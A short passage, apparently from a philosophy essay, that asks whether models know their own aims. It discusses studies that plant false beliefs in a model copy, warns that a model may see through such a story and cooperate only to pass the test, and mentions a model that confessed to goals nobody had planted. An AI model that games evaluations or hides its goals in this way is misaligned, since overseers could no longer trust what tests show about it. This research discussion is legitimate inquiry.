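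It would be hard to make sure that the copy was convinced. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model may not fully adopt a false or implausible belief that someone tries to give it, and if it saw through the story, it might help in order to pass the test. Further training might do more to convince it but could also change its aim. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour shifted. For now, a model's behaviour when its circumstances change is better evidence of an ultimate aim than its answer when asked, though the answer may help researchers choose which circumstances to change.

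If models have desires and beliefs, these experiments count against both of Descartes' theses. The model that chose correctly for Samsa but couldn't report his weights would count against self-intimation, at least if choosing for him counts as a desire of its own. The model that confessed to goals nobody had planted would count against infallibility if it believed its confession. A Cartesian can reject both conditions. Descartes held that to will something is to be aware of willing it, so he would want to know whether a model is aware of anything before accepting it as a counterexample.
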